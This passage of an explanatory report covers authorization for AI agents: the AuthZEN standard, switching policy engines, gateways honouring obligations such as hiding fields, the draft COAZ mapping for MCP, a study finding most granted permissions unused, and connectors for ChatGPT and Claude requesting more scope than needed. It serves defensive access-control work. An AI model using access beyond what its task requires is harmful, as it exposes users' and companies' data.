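The market for policy engines is still unsettled. In October 2026, Oso announced that it had sold its hosted authorization service to Tiny and that most of its team was leaving for Temporal to work on authorization for agents. The service continues, but its customers have good reason to find out how hard it would be to switch to another service.

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN standard makes one part of switching authorization engines easier, because a gateway can send the new engine the same requests it sent the old one. The foundation's members approved the standard by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). Cerbos, which sells an engine based on written policies, already supports it.

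Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* explains that the standard deliberately leaves open how an engine reaches its decision. A company that moves from a relationship engine to Cedar can keep its gateway but has to rewrite its rules and supply the relationships in a different form. It also has to test the new engine carefully, because the engine can accept a correctly formatted request and still make the wrong decision. For example, the gateway might send the refund's amount to an engine whose new rules don't use it.

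Along with a yes or no, an answer can include instructions, such as to hide certain fields. The gateway and the engine must interpret these instructions the same way. A gateway that acts only on the "yes" and ignores the instructions would return the case file with the customer's password still in it.

In July 2026, Tulshibagwale and Olivier announced that the working group had split COAZ into a general framework and a version for MCP. The MCP version has a default mapping for every type of message, so a gateway can check a tool even if its developer has done nothing to prepare for this. But the default mapping doesn't specify that one of issue_refund's arguments identifies an order, so the developer must declare this before a relationship engine can check whose order it is. Both documents are early drafts, and the foundation's members haven't approved either yet.

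### What agents are given in practice

A company can run a good policy engine and still give its agents far more permissions than they need. Oso and the data security company Cyera examined 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers and found that 96% went unused. On average, each worker had 1,500 permissions and used about 60, but an agent treated as its user would get all 1,500.

Oso sells an authorization product, so it had a commercial interest in the findings. Unused permissions also aren't always unnecessary, since someone may need access to a backup system only once in five years. But even if half of the unused permissions were necessary, an agent acting as the average worker would have about 720 it didn't need. The study measured people's permissions, so it shows what agents could inherit but not how often companies let them.

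Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) reports that data has leaked from systems that use MCP and agents, and that researchers have found several critical software flaws. These incidents show that the danger is real, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many systems ran safely.

The most direct evidence about real products is still Zhu and colleagues' finding that six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more authority than their tools needed. They could check this from outside because the connectors' scopes were visible and Google publishes what each scope allows. A company could check its own agents by comparing each agent's permissions with a few months of logged calls. Permissions that an agent never used would be candidates for removal, and someone who knows the work could pick out the few it needs for rare cases.
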